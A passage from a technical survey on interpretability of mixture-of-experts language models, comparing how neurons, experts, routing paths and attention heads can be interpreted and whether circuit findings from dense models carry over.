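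*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares dense and MoE models under the most closely matched training conditions. The researchers trained small 19-layer models of both kinds on 10 billion tokens, with nearly the same amount of computation per token. They tested whether single coordinates of each layer's MLP output had a recognisable meaning. A language model described a coordinate from passages where its value was high, and the score measured how much better the description fitted new passages for that coordinate than for others. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard MoE model 0.268, even though the MoE model predicted text better. A likely reason for the MoE model's lower score is that all its experts write to the same coordinates. A modified model in which each expert had its own coordinate scored 0.523. These scores show that routing can change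 how a layer represents information, but they don't measure whether any circuit survived.

Upcycling, which builds an MoE model from a trained dense one, allows a better test. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes a method that copies the dense model's attention layers, normalisation, embeddings and output layer. It replaces some of the MLPs with MoE layers in which every expert starts as a copy of the old MLP, adds routers with random weights, and continues training.

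Before that training begins, all the experts in a layer give the same output. If their gate weights sum to one, the new layer computes exactly what the old MLP did, whichever experts run. Every circuit therefore carries over at first, and a route flip changes nothing. As training continues, the experts diverge and flips begin to change the layer's output. Researchers could test one circuit at successive checkpoints, with fixed and with free routing, to see when it stops working. Continuing to train the dense model on the same data would show how much of the change comes from training alone.

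### Neurons in experts and neurons in dense MLPs

Researchers have disagreed most about the second assumption, that a component plays one role. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that sparse routing reduces this sharing. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, each from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. They tried every layer of 12 models, and every expert in the MoE models, and kept the best result for each concept. They scored the classifiers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most positive examples and raises few false alarms.

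With a single neuron, MoE models often came close to the best possible score, while dense models needed more neurons. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, had a smaller advantage than models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

Part of this advantage may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the examples. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95, unless the researchers balance the classes again. The routing also leaves few examples. Of 5,000 tokens, an average expert in Qwen3 receives about 310, and only a quarter of those, about 80, are for testing. Picking the best of 6,144 experts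 on so few examples favours experts that scored well by chance.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives evidence that sorting matters. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two MoE models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The clean responses are still real when the model runs, because the router always does this sorting. But they belong to the router and the neuron together, and an edit that changes routing can send the neuron tokens on which nobody has tested it.

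Cammarata questioned whether dense neurons are as tangled as most researchers think in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since they can mean different things, and estimates that in the dense Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata finds dense and MoE models roughly similar, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

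*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives more detailed measurements from an MoE model. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations for each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. inneratom-ai points out that the 7.8% of neurons kept excludes the shared expert, which was left intact. Including it raises the share to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

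inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model has to keep 38% of its neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, while the largest needs only 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number it keeps per token is still higher, at about 286,000 compared with 14,000. Even if most neurons are easy to describe, a complete circuit in a large model may contain too many to check by hand.

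A neuron can also have different roles in different prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A circuit claim about a neuron with several roles can be correct for one kind of prompt and wrong for another, in both dense and MoE models.

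### One task per expert, or many

Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts have narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 texts in which its output, multiplied by its gate weight, was largest. A language model wrote a one-sentence label based on these texts and the words the expert promoted. A second language model used the label to distinguish ten texts that activated the expert from ten that didn't. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3 handles the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

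Using a method called RouterInterp, Lasy and colleagues found that an expert's best predictors fall into about 11 unrelated clusters. The method's explanations often combine unrelated topics, such as C++ preprocessor directives with herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such experts. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Second, if a training batch covers only a few topics, load balancing pushes the router to spread the tokens of each topic over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens probably covered many topics.

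Lasy and colleagues tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under stricter conditions, with 15 positive and 85 negative texts per expert.

| Method | Mean F1, GPT-OSS-20B | Mean F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from the texts with the largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These scores are on a different scale from the 0.8, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. The studies differ more in how they chose positive texts. Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from the texts on which an expert had its largest outputs, whereas Lasy and colleagues accepted any text with a token that the router had sent to the expert. An expert could have one main task when its output is large and still run on many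 unrelated tokens. In that case, a label based on its largest outputs would help predict how removing the expert changes the model's behavior on the texts it affects most, but would miss side effects on other texts.

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether their labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote new prompts where the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any active expert with a positive contribution meets this standard. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time, while an average OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens. The labels therefore predict an expert's activation better than its contribution to the output. The test also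 did not remove any experts.

### Paths across layers

Ye and colleagues propose a larger unit, the path of top-ranked experts that a token follows through several layers. They recorded these paths for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens in layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B. Tokens with identical paths had related meanings, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed different paths depending on whether it appeared in a clock time, before a list or in a Python type annotation.

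With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so two tokens that share one are likely to be similar in some way. A control by Ye and colleagues supports this reading. They clustered tokens by the part of the residual stream that the routers can read and, separately, by the part they can't. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable in both cases. In samples of ten tokens, clusters from the readable part had 4.3 different tokens on average, while clusters from the unreadable part mostly repeated a single token, with an average of 1.1. Paths group tokens by function more than by spelling, but they aren't unusual in being interpretable.

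*What MoE Routing Controls* tested whether such paths affect what Qwen3-30B-A3B writes. It raised the router scores of the experts on a chosen path so that the router selected them across a range of middle layers. Forcing the colon of a type annotation onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. Part of this effect came from the text, since one digit makes the next more likely, but forcing only the first four tokens still raised the share to 60%.

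Concepts were harder to control. Forcing a path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as likely as forcing a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1%. Of nine concepts, the intervention had a strong effect on religion and money, a weak effect on law, and no reliable effect on the other six. It also gave each forced expert a gate weight of about 0.96, whereas a top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. The religion path still had an effect at a weight of 0.42, but none at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, forcing the religion path had no effect. A path can therefore cause behaviour in some cases, but the fact that tokens with one meaning share a path doesn't establish that the path produces the meaning.

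### Specialization that resists interpretation

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that experts or their routes are easier to understand than the rest of the model. Because a router is linear, tokens with similar inputs must get similar scores. They confirmed this with token pairs from five MoE models, but also found that very different inputs can get similar scores. Patterns of expert use therefore follow from how the model arranges its activations, and researchers don't fully understand that arrangement in dense models either.

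Expert routing can be counterintuitive. When different models solved the same mathematics problem, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than when they solved different problems. In deep layers, a model sometimes used nearly identical experts to process unrelated prompts, but different experts once it began generating the answers. The experts used for a prompt did not predict those used for the answer. This matters for circuits because many experiments, including causal tracing, measure effects only at the last token of the prompt.

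These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, because they concern different things: the response of one neuron, the largest outputs of one expert, all the tokens that reach that expert, and sequences of experts. None of them supports treating an expert as having the same role in every context. A circuit claim is safer if it names the expert and the kinds of token researchers tested.

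### What may carry over

Attention heads are the parts of a circuit most likely to carry over, because their weights are the same for every token and upcycling copies them from the dense model. A head that copies a name from one position to another could do so in both models. In Li and colleagues' comparison, attention raised the log probability of the right answer by 2.96 in Mistral and 3.03 in Mixtral. The head's inputs and effects can still change, because its input includes the outputs of earlier experts and its own output feeds into later routers.

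Shared experts also run for every token, but they rarely complete a task alone. Li and colleagues disabled different sets of experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and measured how often the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. The rate was 85% for the intact model, 3% with only the shared expert, 0% with only the top routed expert, and 82% with both. Some of this drop may be general damage from disabling so much of the model at once, but a circuit for recalling facts in this model probably needs routed experts as well as the shared one.

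Findings about whole ranges of layers seem to transfer too. In dense models, the middle layers represent different languages in similar ways, while the first and last layers are more specific to each language. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how four MoE models route translated sentences and found the same pattern, although most languages didn't show it in OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English. They then made the routers favour middle-layer experts that the model uses for a task in English, which raised accuracy in other languages by 1% to 2% across three models and two tasks. The same intervention outside the middle layers only lowered accuracy, so the edit helped where the dense finding would predict.

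Routed experts can also be dependable parts of a circuit if their scores are far from a routing tie. The routing margin describes only the lowest-ranked selected expert, and higher-ranked experts can withstand larger score changes. Let m_i be the gap between selected expert i's score and the highest score among the unselected experts. The half-margin condition then applies to each expert separately, so the router still selects expert i if the edit changes every score by less than m_i/2.

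In the four-expert layer, this gap is 1.1 for A and 0.1 for B. An edit that shifts scores by up to 0.5 may replace B but can't remove A. If C replaces B at nearly the same score, A's gate weight barely changes. Top-ranked experts also often contribute the most. If the top expert in Qwen3 has a gate weight of 0.42, the other seven share 0.58, so the lowest-ranked of them has at most 0.083.

A circuit built from top-ranked experts may therefore survive many flips among the lower-ranked ones. Researchers can check this by recording m_i for each expert in the circuit, on every prompt, before making an edit. This checks only whether the experts are selected. A flip in an earlier layer can still change a top-ranked expert's input, and so its output.
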